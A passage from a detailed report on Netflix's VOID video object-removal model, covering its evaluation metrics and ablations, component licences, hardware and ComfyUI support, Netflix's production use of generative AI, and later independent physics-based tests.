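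$$\text{FVD} = \lVert \mu_R - \mu_G \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_R + \Sigma_G - 2(\Sigma_R \Sigma_G)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_R$ and $\Sigma_R$ are the mean and covariance for the correct videos, and $\mu_G$ and $\Sigma_G$ are those for a system's outputs. Identical sets would score 0.

VOID had an FVD score of 260, and the next best system, Generative Omnimatte, had 438. Unterthiner and colleagues found that when two models' scores were less than 50 apart, people preferred the one with the better score only about as often as chance. They preferred it much more often when the gap was larger, and the gap of 178 here is well above 50. However, that study used short clips of a robot arm and estimated the scores from 256 videos.

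Forty clips is a very small sample for FVD. In tests by Luo and colleagues, FVD needed about 4,350 clips from one dataset and 4,700 from another to settle within 5% of its value at 5,000 clips. The covariance of 400 numbers has 80,200 separate entries, too many to estimate reliably from 40 clips. Small samples also raise FVD, even when both sets of videos come from the same source, so a score of 260 means little by itself. The comparison between systems is more useful because they all ran on the same 40 clips and the inflation affects every score.

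FVD also measures motion less well than its inventors hoped. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) examined videos with distortions that flickered from frame to frame. In the features that FVD uses, differences in appearance contributed more to the distance than the flicker did. A clip can therefore flicker and still score well if its individual frames look realistic, so some of VOID's lead might come from cleaner frames.

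Another problem with using FVD to check physics is that it compares whole sets of videos, rather than each output with its own correct answer. If VOID sent a ball left in one clip and right in another, when it should have done the reverse, FVD might hardly change.

#### The VLM judge with the correct answer

The last column in the table avoids that problem. Gemini 3 Pro scored each output on the same six criteria, but this time it also received the correct video. VOID scored 25.10 out of 30, and MiniMax-Remover came second with 22.83.

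VOID ranked first on nearly all the measures, but the order of the other systems varied a good deal between them. Generative Omnimatte was third with Gemini on the real clips and last here, but second on FVD. ProPainter was last with Gemini on the real clips and second on PSNR here.

This test gave VOID a large advantage because 30 of the 40 clips came from the same two sources as its training pairs, with similar household objects and the same rule about what happens when a person disappears. None of the other systems had trained for that. Motamed and colleagues kept the test videos out of the training set. But the training set reuses HUMOTO's sequences, so if the team held out single videos and not whole sequences, VOID may have trained on the same mug falling in a different room.

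The synthetic test is good evidence that VOID learned the task from its training pairs. The 75 real clips are more useful for judging whether this carries over to real footage, although they have no correct answers to compare against.

### Tests of VOID's parts

Motamed and colleagues tested the second pass, the VLM, the training data and the mask separately, all on real clips. Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge, so there are no other ratings against which to check its scores for bias towards its own masks.

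#### The second pass

For the ten clips that the VLM had flagged as needing a second pass, the scores were:

| | Physics | Object removal | Background | Consistency | Preservation | Sharpness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 2.90 | 4.20 | 3.70 | 3.80 | 4.90 | 4.00 | 23.5 |
| Second pass | 3.90 | 4.90 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 4.80 | 4.20 | 26.0 |

The VLM seems to have picked out difficult clips, since their physics score after the first pass was well below VOID's average of 3.66.

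Physics improved most, which is a little surprising because the second pass follows the motion of the first. Gemini may have counted a bending guitar as a physics error, which would be reasonable. The gain in object removal is harder to explain this way, but the second pass's additional training and stronger guidance may have contributed.

A one-point rise in the average across ten clips is ten points in total, which could come from large improvements in just three or four clips. Even if the gain is real, it raises the average across 75 clips by only 0.13 points, so the second pass explains little of VOID's lead over Runway. It may still be well worth running for someone whose clip shows a falling guitar.

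#### Three VLMs as mask-makers

The team next gave the same clicks to three VLMs and had VOID use the masks that each one produced.

| Mask-maker | Physics | Object removal | Background | Sharpness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.66 | 4.82 | 4.10 | 4.22 | 26.12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.49 | 4.17 | 3.60 | 4.11 | 24.34 |
| Qwen | 3.75 | 4.23 | 3.54 | 3.42 | 23.91 |

Motamed and colleagues write that Gemini's masks were the most reliable and particularly improved physics and background. The background scores support this, but Qwen's masks did slightly better than Gemini's on physics.

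That difference of 0.09 is probably noise. The team reports no margins of error, but if physics scores have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points across clips, the standard error of an average over 75 clips is $1.2/\sqrt{75} \approx 0.14$. The 95% margin for the difference between two such averages is then about 0.4, though using the same clips for both versions should narrow it somewhat. By this rough estimate, none of the three mask-makers has a clear advantage on physics.

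Gemini's lead in object removal is odd because Segment Anything 2 outlines the removed object before the VLM runs, so the outline should be the same with any VLM. Better information about where the affected areas overlap the object may have helped VOID erase it cleanly. Gemini, as the judge, may also have given higher scores to results that matched its own predictions. Scores from GPT-5.2 for the same three sets of clips would help test this.

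#### One source of training pairs or two

For the next test, the team trained three versions of VOID on 1,200 pairs each. One used only Kubric's colliding objects, another used only HUMOTO's people and household items, and the third used 600 pairs from each. The full version used all of the roughly 6,400 pairs.

| Training pairs | Physics | Background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 from Kubric | 2.63 | 2.33 | 20.36 |
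| 1,200 from HUMOTO | 2.50 | 2.36 | 20.12 |
| 600 from each | 3.04 | 2.31 | 21.93 |
| All pairs | 3.66 | 4.10 | 26.12 |

The mixed version scored at least 0.4 points higher on physics than either of the others with the same amount of data. This is probably because Kubric contains no people letting go of things and HUMOTO has few collisions between moving objects, so a model trained on both is more likely to have covered the situations in the real clips.

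Mixing the sources left the background score at about 2.3, while adding more data raised it to 4.10. All three versions trained on small datasets scored far below Generative Omnimatte's 3.81 for background, even though VOID started from that model's weights. Training on a small dataset seems to have made the model worse at backgrounds. It may have needed more examples to adapt to the new masks, or it may have picked up too much of the plain look of rendered rooms.

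#### The training pairs and the mask compared

The last version used all the training pairs but a much coarser mask, which marked the removed object in black and everything else in light grey. The model could therefore change any part of the frame, and no VLM predicted where the changes would be. Comparing this version with Generative Omnimatte and the full VOID gives a rough idea of what the pairs and the mask each added.

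| Version | Physics | Background | Preservation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Omnimatte | 2.30 | 3.81 | 4.92 | 24.34 |
| VOID's pairs, coarse mask | 3.30 | 3.04 | 4.22 | 23.39 |
| VOID's pairs, quadmask | 3.66 | 4.10 | 4.88 | 26.12 |

Training on the new pairs raised the physics score by a full point without the quadmask. Adding the quadmask raised it by another 0.36, which is close to the rough margin of error above. So about three quarters of the improvement in physics came with the training pairs.

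The pairs alone also made some results worse. The coarse-mask version scored lower than Generative Omnimatte on background and scene preservation, and its total was almost a point lower. Because it could change the whole frame, it presumably altered things it should have left alone. The quadmask fixed this, raising the background score by 1.06 points and the preservation score by 0.66. It seems to help mainly by keeping changes in the right places, with a smaller and less certain benefit for the motion itself.

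The version of VOID's video model that used the coarse mask still scored 3.30 on physics, ahead of Runway's 2.61, even though that mask doesn't show that a guitar will fall or where it will land. The model must have learned something from the training pairs about what happens when a support or an obstacle is removed. The text prompts may also have helped, as they may have with the full version.

The test can't show whether the quadmask needs its fourth value, which marks overlap. The coarse mask lacks both that value and any prediction of the affected area, so the prediction alone might explain the entire gain. To separate the two effects, the team would have to train a version whose mask includes the VLM's predicted area but doesn't mark the overlap.

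## The release of April 2026 and what others can do with it

An outside team could run that missing test of the overlap value, because the code already has a setting for it. Turning the quadmask off in *pipeline_void.py* rounds the overlap value down from 63 to 0 and changes the affected area's value from 127 to 128. The mask still contains the VLM's prediction but no longer marks the overlap. For a fair comparison, the team would have to retrain the video model on these simpler masks. Retraining requires training pairs, several expensive processors, and permission from Netflix and other companies.

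### What Netflix published

Netflix put the code on GitHub and the model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Motamed and colleagues list these parts:

- two checkpoints, of which only the one for the first pass is required
- code for running both passes, with sample clips
- training scripts for both passes
- the mask program, including the tools for clicking on objects and correcting masks
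- the code that generates the training pairs
- a notebook that installs everything and runs VOID on a sample clip
- an online demo

The release does not include the finished training pairs. Motamed and colleagues cite "licensing constraints on the underlying datasets" and instead offer the code that makes the pairs.

Anyone can rebuild the Kubric pairs, since the program fetches the scanned objects from Google's servers. The example command makes 200 pairs, so ten runs would produce slightly more than the roughly 1,900 used to train VOID. The HUMOTO pairs take more work because a user has to ask Adobe for the recordings, install Blender, and download the characters Remy and Sophie with a free Adobe account. The code includes a file listing which objects may move in each sequence, so users don't have to decide this themselves.

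Adobe Research's *HUMOTO Dataset Subset and Preview* makes a tenth of the recordings available without a request. At VOID's average of about six pairs per sequence, that would yield roughly 450 pairs. Even the versions of VOID trained on 1,200 pairs produced poor backgrounds, so a serious attempt at retraining would need the full dataset.

### What Apache 2.0 allows

Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, lets anyone use, change and redistribute the files for free, including commercially, as The Decoder reported in *Netflix open-sources VOID, an AI framework that erases video objects*. A company could build VOID into a paid editing program and keep its own changes secret.

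If the company passes the files on, it must include a copy of the licence, keep the existing copyright notices and mark the files it has changed. The licence also covers any of the contributors' patents that using their work would otherwise infringe, but a user who sues, claiming that the software infringes a patent, loses that protection. The licence doesn't let anyone market a product under Netflix's name, and Netflix gives no warranty.

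Netflix can only license what it has the right to license, however, and VOID depends on work by several other organisations:

| Part | Role in VOID | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-Fun | Base video model | Free for research; businesses must register |
| HUMOTO | Recordings behind most training pairs | On request, with separate research and commercial licences |
| Go-with-the-Flow | Warped noise for the second pass | Apache 2.0 plus a duty to credit its authors |
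| Segment Anything 2 | Outline of the removed object | Apache 2.0 |
| Segment Anything 3 | Outlines of affected objects | Meta's own licence |
| Gemini | Prediction of what the removal affects | Google's online service, which needs an access key |

#### The base model

The terms of the base model, CogVideoX-Fun, matter most for businesses. Alibaba PAI releases its code under Apache 2.0 but its 5-billion-parameter transformer under a separate CogVideoX licence. ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces that licence in *The CogVideoX License 2024* and classes it as non-commercial.

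Businesses can use the model for free once they register, as long as their service gets no more than 1 million visits a month. Above that, they need a further agreement. The licence forbids military use and anything that may undermine China's "national security and national unity". Unlike Apache 2.0, it can be revoked. Disputes go to a court in Beijing.

The European Open Source AI Index lists the licence of a closely related model, CogVideoX1.5-5B, as Apache 2.0. But ScanCode LicenseDB's entry is the better guide because it links to the licence file of the exact version that VOID uses.

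These terms apply to anyone who runs Netflix's own code, because it needs the base model and loads VOID's checkpoint on top of it. ComfyUI's package leaves out Alibaba's transformer, but the terms might still apply, because VOID's first-pass checkpoint seems to hold a complete, retrained copy of that transformer and not just Netflix's changes. *ComfyUI VOID*, shanef3d's set of add-ons for ComfyUI, lists the checkpoint at about 10 gigabytes, which is the size of five billion parameters at two bytes each.

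The CogVideoX licence doesn't allow sublicensing. If VOID's checkpoints count as a version of CogVideoX, Netflix may not have been free to offer them under the broader terms of Apache 2.0. But Netflix might have its own agreement with the licence's owners, and the law on whether copyright covers trained weights is unsettled. A student can probably ignore the question. A small post-production company can register for free, which removes most of the doubt. A video app with several million visits a month would need legal advice before relying on the Apache terms.

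#### Thirteen names in the credits

Go-with-the-Flow, the source of the warped noise, comes with a different condition. Burgert and colleagues added a Section 10 to the Apache licence. Anyone who uses their work to make videos for a film, or for any other production with credits, must name all thirteen of the paper's authors in those credits.

Netflix's second-pass code uses a noise-warping program, so an editor who runs the second pass on even one shot may have to add thirteen names to the film's closing credits. The first pass starts from ordinary noise, so it shouldn't trigger this credit requirement. VOID's model page doesn't mention the requirement.

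#### Asking for HUMOTO

Running VOID doesn't require HUMOTO, but anyone who wants to retrain the model has to request HUMOTO from Adobe Research, which handles requests by hand and gives research groups priority over individuals. A company would have to ask for a commercial licence through a separate contact.

INSAIT is on Adobe's list of institutions with a research licence. Netflix isn't, but the list covers only universities and research institutions, so Netflix could have a commercial licence that the list wouldn't show.

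#### How open the whole system is

VOID is much more open than a commercial editor like Runway's Aleph. Outsiders can read its code, run it on their own machines, change it and retrain it, but they can't reproduce it exactly without the original training pairs. The European Open Source AI Index also describes part of the training data for CogVideoX, VOID's base model, as closed. The published results also depended on a Gemini model that only Google could run.

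### The Gemini model behind the published results

Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March 2026, 25 days before VOID came out (Google, 2026). Requests for the old name now go to its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. So even on the day of the release, users couldn't make masks with the model that Motamed and colleagues used for their main results.

The new Gemini model may make better or worse masks than its predecessor. The choice of VLM affected VOID's total score in the paper's tests, so a user who gets worse results than the paper's can't easily tell whether the new model is the cause.

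The switch also caused trouble at first. One paying developer, replying to Google's *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026), reported getting only "unavailable" errors from the new model for days. Google's list showed no shutdown date for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as of 13 October 2026. But Google announced further Gemini retirements on 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), so anyone building on the mask program will probably have to change models from time to time.

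The released mask program also uploads the clip to Google, where Gemini analyzes it. A studio might not allow this for an unreleased film. *Netflix Open-Sources VOID Model for Video Object Deletion*, a short summary of a Reddit post, says that VOID allows local video processing "without cloud dependencies", which is true of the video model but not of the mask program.

Editors can avoid using Gemini by drawing the affected area by hand, which is slow but needs no VLM. They can also use jaskirat05's *ComfyUI NetflixVoid*, which replaces Gemini with Gemma 4, an open-weights Google model that can run on their own computers. Motamed and colleagues didn't test Gemma, so their scores don't measure how good its masks are.

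### Was VOID Netflix's first open AI model?

Several websites described VOID as a first for Netflix. The Recursive's *Netflix Collaborates with INSAIT to Launch Breakthrough AI Video Editing Tool* called it Netflix Research's "first publicly available AI tool". The summary of the Reddit post called it the company's "first public model release". AI-Radar's *Netflix Opens Up to the AI Community with VOID* made the narrower claim that it was Netflix's first AI model on Hugging Face. Netflix makes none of these claims on its model page or in its code repository.

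The two broader claims are wrong, at least if machine learning counts as AI. In 2016, Netflix released VMAF, a program that predicts how viewers would rate the quality of a compressed video. VMAF uses a small model, trained on viewers' ratings, to combine several measurements of the picture. Netflix published the model along with the code. It is much smaller than VOID and doesn't generate anything, so people who use "AI" to mean generative AI may not have thought of it.

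Go-with-the-Flow is an earlier video generation model with ties to Netflix. Burgert and colleagues published the paper in January 2025, fifteen months before VOID, and one version of the model is built on CogVideoX. Ten of the thirteen authors list Netflix's Eyeline Studios as an affiliation, and two others list Netflix itself. Eyeline Labs hosts the weights on Hugging Face.

Even AI-Radar's version needs a qualification, because a Netflix studio had already released a video model on Hugging Face under another name. VOID may well be the first model that Netflix released there under its own name.

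### What it takes to run VOID

Motamed and colleagues say their notebook needs a graphics card with at least 40 gigabytes of memory, such as Nvidia's A100, which is a data-centre card. Even expensive gaming cards usually have 24 or 32 gigabytes, so most people would have to rent a suitable card.

The model files take up less than half of the 40 gigabytes. shanef3d lists the first-pass transformer at about 10 gigabytes, a compressed text encoder at about 5, and the network that encodes and decodes the video at about 1.5. The transformer's intermediate results probably take up much of the rest.

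The repository's default settings save memory by storing the transformer's weights in 8 bits instead of 16 and moving idle parts of the model to the computer's main memory. Another setting moves the model in smaller pieces, which saves more memory but takes longer. Alibaba PAI reports running models from the CogVideoX-Fun family on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory, so 40 is probably a comfortable amount for VOID and not a hard minimum.

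#### ComfyUI

Video editors who don't want to work from a command line can use VOID in ComfyUI, where they build the process on screen by connecting boxes. ComfyUI added support for VOID about a month after the model's release. Talmaj (2026) proposed the code on 14 April in *Void model*, pull request 13403, which asked the project's maintainers to accept the change. ComfyUI first had to support CogVideoX. In the pull request for that, Talmaj credits the code to another developer, kijai, and says it worked well with VOID. The maintainers accepted the CogVideoX code on 29 April and the VOID code on 6 May. ComfyUI (2026) dates the first version with VOID, 0.21.0, to 11 May.

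The work revealed a problem that could affect anyone who chooses an unusual clip length. CogVideoX handles its compressed frames in pairs. If there is an odd number of them, the model fills the last pair with a frame from the start of the clip, which can disturb the real frame beside it. According to a note in Talmaj's code, this causes visible jitter and makes subjects disappear near the end. ComfyUI therefore shortens such clips, for example from 49 frames to 45.

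CodeRabbit, an automated code reviewer, raised eight points about an early version. It warned that resizing the quadmask could blur its four values together, and that users couldn't repeat a second-pass result exactly because they had no way to fix the random noise. Two days before the maintainers accepted the code, it still had two complaints:

- The program loaded the whole clip into the graphics card's memory to estimate motion, although it needs only two frames at a time. Long clips could therefore cause a crash.
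- The program didn't correct the estimated motion after resizing it, so the noise would move too little. This applies only to picture sizes that aren't multiples of eight, so VOID's standard 384 × 672 should be safe.

These warnings came from an automated tool, and a developer may have had good reasons to leave the code as it was. But some users did run into an error that made VOID fail, which Talmaj fixed in the next version of ComfyUI, 0.21.1.

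ComfyUI's guide warns that VOID may do badly if the motion is chaotic or the object to remove fills most of the frame. The guide's examples are ordinary removals. Its ready-made template removes a snowboarder, and the guide suggests prompts like "empty kitchen counter, daylight, tiles visible". Because the template outlines only the object to remove, a beginner who uses it to remove a guitarist may wrongly blame the model when the guitar stays in the air.

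#### The Diffusers pipeline and smaller versions

Programmers can use *pipeline_void.py* to run VOID with a few lines of Python through Diffusers, a widely used code library for image and video models. They still have to supply a finished quadmask, and the program still downloads Alibaba's 20-gigabyte base model.

Other developers have compressed VOID. *ComfyUI NetflixVoid* uses a version by caiovicentino1 called PQ5, a name that suggests about five bits per parameter. That would shrink the transformer from 10 gigabytes to a little over 3, which would fit easily on an ordinary gaming card. The intermediate results would still need memory, and rounding the weights so heavily could make the pictures or the motion worse.

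## Netflix's use of generative AI in film-making, 2025–2026

Netflix has not said that it uses VOID on its films or series. Its *Q1 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), which came out two weeks after VOID, described the company's plans for generative AI without mentioning the model. Netflix also did not mention VOID in July, when it told investors how widely its productions were using such tools.

TVBEurope's *Netflix looks to the VOID for AI video editing* describes VOID as a tool that lets film-makers change a scene without reshooting it. That is a fair account of its purpose, but Netflix presents the model as research.

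### Removing wires, rigs and crew by hand

Film crews often have to put things in front of the camera that the audience shouldn't see, such as the wires that hold up a stunt performer. Visual effects artists take them out afterwards. Dinur, in *Post Production*, names tracking, extraction, roto and integration among the stages of effects work. To remove a wire from in front of a brick wall, an artist might:

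1. track the camera's movement, so that anything added to the wall stays in place
2. make a clean picture of the wall, from a separate take or from frames where the wire is elsewhere
3. trace the performer's outline frame by frame (rotoscoping, or "roto"), so that the new bricks don't cover a hand
4. match the patch to the grain, focus and light of the footage

Four seconds of film has 96 frames, and an editor removing an object may need to adjust its outline in most of them. This kind of work takes days by hand, according to the blog post *Netflix releases VOID, an AI tool that removes objects from video*.

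VOID's physics would be a problem when removing a wire that holds up a performer. The performer has to stay in the air, but VOID's training pairs show objects falling when they lose their support. An editor would have to make sure the mask marked the performer as something to keep, in effect using VOID as an ordinary inpainting tool.

VOID's handling of physics is more useful when removing something should change the action. If a trailer editor hides a character who is carrying a suitcase, for example, the suitcase should fall. An artist working by hand would have to film a falling suitcase separately or animate a digital one, then fit it into the shot.

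### How far VOID is from film delivery

Netflix's delivery specification, version 5.1, sets the ultra-high-definition frame at 3840 × 2160 pixels, about 8.3 million in all. VOID's default frame is 672 × 384, or about 258,000 pixels, so it would have to be enlarged nearly six times in each dimension to fill the larger frame. Software can do this, but it has to generate the missing detail, such as the strings of a falling guitar.

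Netflix's *VFX Best Practices* asks for effects shots at least 3840 pixels wide and advises artists never to work below the delivery resolution. Enlarging VOID's output at the end would go against that advice.

The specification also requires 12 bits per colour channel for high-dynamic-range video, which gives 4,096 levels, and finished effects shots must normally be delivered as 16-bit image files. An ordinary video file usually has 256 levels, so visible bands may appear if a colourist brightens a smooth evening sky.

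Length is less of a problem, since many shots in an edited film are shorter than VOID's maximum of about eight seconds.

An artist could avoid some of this by keeping the original footage outside the areas the mask marks for change, and taking only the guitar and the wall behind it from VOID. That patch would still look softer than its surroundings. VOID might be more useful for what Dinur calls a "temp", a rough version of an effect that editors can use until the final one is ready. Netflix allows lower-quality files for editing and reviews, but not for final delivery.

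### From a collapsing building to 300 titles

Netflix has described using generative AI in its productions mostly to add things to a shot. The makers of *El Eternauta*, an Argentine science-fiction series released in 2025, wanted to show a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. According to TheWrap's *Inside Netflix’s Bid to Supercharge Faster, More Efficient VFX*, they had already committed their budget elsewhere and were running out of time. They turned to Eyeline Studios, Netflix's virtual production and research unit.

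Trend Hunter's *Netflix Debuts Fully AI VFX in the Eternaut Collapse Scene* describes the scene as the first AI-generated shot in the final cut of a Netflix production. According to the article, Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, said the work was about ten times faster than with traditional methods and cost less. Netflix later combined Eyeline Studios with Scanline VFX, an older effects company, and announced the change in *Bringing the Best in VFX and Virtual Production Together as Eyeline*.

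A year later, Netflix's use of generative AI was much wider. In its *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), dated 16 July, Netflix reported that its creative partners had used the technology in roughly 300 titles so far that year, mostly in post-production. Its examples were *Glory* from India, *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* from Brazil and *The American Experiment* from the United States. The work included larger crowds, historical battles and wide shots that establish a setting. According to the headline of Fortune's *Netflix made 17 minutes of a documentary twice as fast* (2026), those 17 minutes also cost half as much.

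The figure of 300 is hard to interpret because Netflix counts titles, not shots, and describes uses at every stage from early concepts to delivery. A series could count because someone planned one scene with an image generator, even if nothing generated reached the screen. But the uses are concentrated in post-production, which suggests that a good deal of generated material did reach the screen. None of the three examples involves removing an object, and Netflix doesn't say how many of the other titles used generative AI for that.

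### When partners need permission

Soon after Sarandos spoke publicly about *El Eternauta*, Netflix published rules for the companies that make its programmes and for "partner vendors". According to TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production*, these vendors may include post-production subcontractors.

Netflix encourages partners to use generative AI for ideas and early experiments, Cartoon Brew reported. But they need written approval for more sensitive uses:

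- creating main characters, fictional worlds or visuals that are critical to the story
- copying or altering an actor's voice or likeness
- training AI on copyrighted works, celebrities' faces or another artist's style without permission
- putting AI-generated material into the finished programme, even a prop or a piece of background

The last rule would cover almost anything VOID produced for the screen. If VOID removed a guitarist from a shot, for example, the guitar left on the floor would be a prop and the wall revealed behind it would be background. A production would therefore need Netflix's approval to use VOID, even though Netflix developed the model.

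Cineuropa reported that custom workflows from vendors and AI studios must meet the same standards at every step.

### InterPositive

Netflix announced on 5 March 2026 that it was buying InterPositive, an AI company that the actor and director Ben Affleck founded in 2022. Bloomberg Government's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026) gives that date, and Netflix's April letter also dates the announcement to March. The companies didn't disclose the price at the time. InterPositive had about a dozen employees, and Affleck became a senior adviser to Netflix.

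InterPositive's tools work on footage that a production has already shot. They can adjust colours, apply visual effects and reframe shots, according to Bloomberg Government. TheWrap's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck’s AI Production Startup* reports that the tools use a model trained on the production's own dailies, the raw footage from each day's filming. The model can help replace a missing shot, correct the lighting or improve a background.

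In Netflix's *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, Affleck explains that earlier AI models did not handle the realities of film-making well, such as lens distortion and the way light changes across a scene. The company therefore filmed its own training data on a soundstage, using the vocabulary of directors and cinematographers. Affleck says the resulting models are deliberately small and focus on film-making techniques, not actors' performances.

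VOID's developers took nearly the opposite approach, relying on simulation. InterPositive needed images that behave like real film footage, and VOID's rendered training pairs are weakest in that respect. The two approaches could complement each other, but Netflix hasn't announced plans to combine them.

### Eyeline and the last 30%

Mohsen Mousavi, a visual effects supervisor and vice-president at Eyeline, has given the most detailed account of how much such tools can do on a real production. View Conference's *Mohsen Mousavi* (2026) lists his talk on generative AI at Eyeline for the conference in Turin on 12–16 October. Фильм Про's *«Не просто жмём кнопки»* ("We don't just press buttons"), a Russian article that links to Variety's report of the talk, gives his estimate that generative models can do 60–70% of the work. The rest is what matters in film, and artists have to do it. They keep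 faces from changing between frames, reach the necessary resolution and give the film-makers full creative control.

VOID has three problems. Guitars can come out bent, the video frames are small, and users have no direct way to make a guitar land on its back at a particular frame.

Mousavi's estimate also sits awkwardly with Sarandos's "ten times faster". Suppose a model does a share $p$ of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual speed. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

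$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

With $p$ at 0.6 to 0.7, the gain is 2.5 to 3.3 times. A tenfold gain needs $p = 0.9$. If the last 30% is the slowest part, the real gain would be smaller than the formula predicts, and the documentary made twice as fast would be a more typical result. Both executives could still be right, since Sarandos was talking about a single shot of a collapsing building, which doesn't require keeping a face consistent.

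According to Фильм Про, Eyeline starts with an actor's filmed performance and uses AI to change the location, crowd, lighting or even camera position, rather than generating whole shots from a text prompt. For *Brasil 70*, a drama about the 1970 World Cup, it combined real footage, conventional computer graphics and AI-generated material to fill the stadiums. Mousavi said this would have been "very, very difficult" by traditional methods on the same budget.

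Water remains a problem because the models' results are unpredictable. Eyeline wants artists to be able to control the water's thickness, speed and foam at chosen moments. Mousavi pointed out that effects artists often need to break the physics of a fluid to get the look they want. Shots of a stunt performer on a wire also often need to break the laws of physics. This limits how much a studio would gain from a model that always got the physics right.

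### Jobs, craft and cost

In *Animation And VFX Leaders Discuss AI And Jobs At View Conference*, Lang (2026) reported that studio heads at the Turin conference discussed whether and how they could protect their workers. In *View Conference's AI Sales Pitches Were Exhausting*, Lang (2026) contrasted film-makers who had come to share their craft with AI promoters who insisted that everyone already used the technology.

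Rotoscoping and clean-up look especially exposed to automation, because they take many hours and audiences never notice them when they are done well. The skill involved is easy to overlook for the same reason. Stephen Pugh worked on Netflix's comedy *Nobody Wants This* as a compositor, combining the separate parts of a shot. He talked about making effects that don't draw attention to themselves in an interview with Priestley (2025), *The undetectable VFX in Netflix's Nobody Wants This*.

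Some journalists have criticized Netflix from the viewer's perspective. May (2026) suggested in *Hate generative AI?* that it might be time to boycott Netflix. In *You've already ingested AI-generated content, boasts Netflix exec*, the A.V. Club took the 300 titles to mean that viewers had already been watching generated material. These articles don't show how many subscribers object.

Netflix's executives reply that the tools serve film-makers. Elizabeth Stone, the chief product and technology officer, said in the InterPositive announcement that innovation should "empower storytellers, not replace them". Bela Bajaria, the chief content officer, said new tools should not replace the work of writers, directors, actors and crews. Affleck argued that storytelling depends on human judgement, which takes decades to build.

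That argument is more reassuring to a director than to someone who traces outlines for a living. Michigan Public's *Netflix acquires Ben Affleck's AI company* (2026) also quotes Affleck as saying that InterPositive's tools "take out all the logistical, difficult, technical stuff", but many effects workers are employed to do that difficult technical work.

Union agreements offer some protection. Netflix's guidance tells partners not to use generative AI to replace roles that unions cover unless agreements are in place, according to Cineuropa. AI was an issue in the 2023 Hollywood strikes, and Netflix bought InterPositive as the unions were starting new contract talks, as The Next Web's *Netflix buys Ben Affleck’s AI filmmaking startup* (2026) reported. But StreamTV Insider's *Netflix publishes partner guidelines for GenAI use in content production* notes that Netflix operates in 190 countries,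 and Hollywood's agreements don't apply in many of them. *El Eternauta*, *Glory* and *Brasil 70* were all made outside the United States.

Netflix also replies that AI makes new things possible. On the July 2025 earnings call, it presented AI as a way to make films and series "better, not just cheaper", according to Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript*. In its July 2026 letter, it said that some productions would have had to leave out key shots without generative AI. If nobody could have afforded the building collapse in *El Eternauta* without AI, then the AI version took no work from artists.

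But in the same letter, Netflix also promises faster work at a lower cost than traditional methods. That implies people could have made some of the shots conventionally, and the savings on those shots probably include some of their pay. Simone Ferriani of Bayes Business School, quoted by Armstrong when the *El Eternauta* shot became public, asked whether AI was there to empower people or replace them. Answering that for the 300 titles would require knowing how many of the shots would otherwise not exist and how many replaced conventional effects work, and Netflix has published neither number.

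## Independent tests, September to November 2026

Outside researchers tested VOID in three studies in the autumn of 2026. In two of them, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai measured whether the remaining objects moved correctly after a removal. The third, by another Chinese team, dealt mostly with shadows, reflections and backgrounds. VOID did well on appearance but much worse on motion than expected from the April results.

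### VideoPhysEdit: simulate first, draw afterwards

In *VideoPhysEdit*, from September, the Fudan team compared VOID with a method of its own, which has the same name as the paper. VOID's video model learned from simulated scenes but runs without a simulator. VideoPhysEdit needs no training of its own, but it runs a simulator for every clip:

1. A vision-language model lists the kinds of object that move or collide. Other programs find these objects in the opening frame and outline them throughout the clip.
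2. VideoPhysEdit divides each object's movement into steady stretches, such as rolling or lying still, and short transitions around impacts.
3. It rebuilds the scene in three dimensions, with a camera, flat surfaces, and a textured sphere or box for each object.
4. It estimates each object's position and rotation in every frame, including frames in which the object is hidden.
5. It searches for masses, starting speeds, friction and bounciness that make the PyBullet simulator reproduce the motion in the clip.
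6. It deletes the chosen object from the simulation and lets the scene run again, then works out where the other objects' new paths would appear in the picture.
7. An image model erases the object from one still frame, and a video generator called Wan-Move animates that frame along the new paths.

In the two-ball collision from VOID's training data, VideoPhysEdit would recover the speeds of both balls, delete ball A and calculate that ball B rolls on. Wan-Move would only have to draw ball B at the calculated positions.

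Finding the right physics in step 5 takes a lot of trial and error. For each attempt, VideoPhysEdit compares the simulated outline $\hat{M}_{i,t}$ of object $i$ in frame $t$ with the real outline $M_{i,t}$. It uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that two outlines share divided by the area they cover together. Over $N$ outlines, the error is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i,t} \left(1 - \text{IoU}(\hat{M}_{i,t}, M_{i,t})\right)$$

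The search starts with the first stretch of motion and adds the later ones in order. At each stage, it keeps the best simulation and up to two alternatives, because several sets of values may fit the early frames equally well. For a clip of a ball and a block, the search raised the IoU from 0.409 to 0.852.

A reconstruction can match an object's outline and still be wrong, since a small ball near the camera looks the same as a large one further away. The Fudan team rebuilt one scene from a frame with a ball in mid-air. The outlines matched well, with an IoU of 0.952, but the ball's centre was off by 2.71 times the size of a nearby block. Using a frame in which the ball touched the block gave a similar IoU, 0.969, but cut the error to 0.156 times the block's size, because the contact determined the ball's depth.

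### The Physical Edit Score

The team ran its tests on PCVE-RigidBench, a set of 129 edits to 20 simulated scenes. PyBullet simulates each scene with and without the edit, so every edit has a correct video for comparison. The team tested VOID on the 30 edits that are removals.

The Physical Edit Score starts from the trajectory error (TE), the average distance in pixels between an object's movement in the edited clip and its movement in the correct one. An object that should have disappeared counts as zero error once it has gone. If it is still visible, its error is its distance from the nearest edge of the picture. The score then compares the edited clip with the unedited one:

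$$\text{PES} = \max\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \text{TE}_i^{\text{edited}}}{\sum_i \text{TE}_i^{\text{unedited}}},\ -1\right)$$

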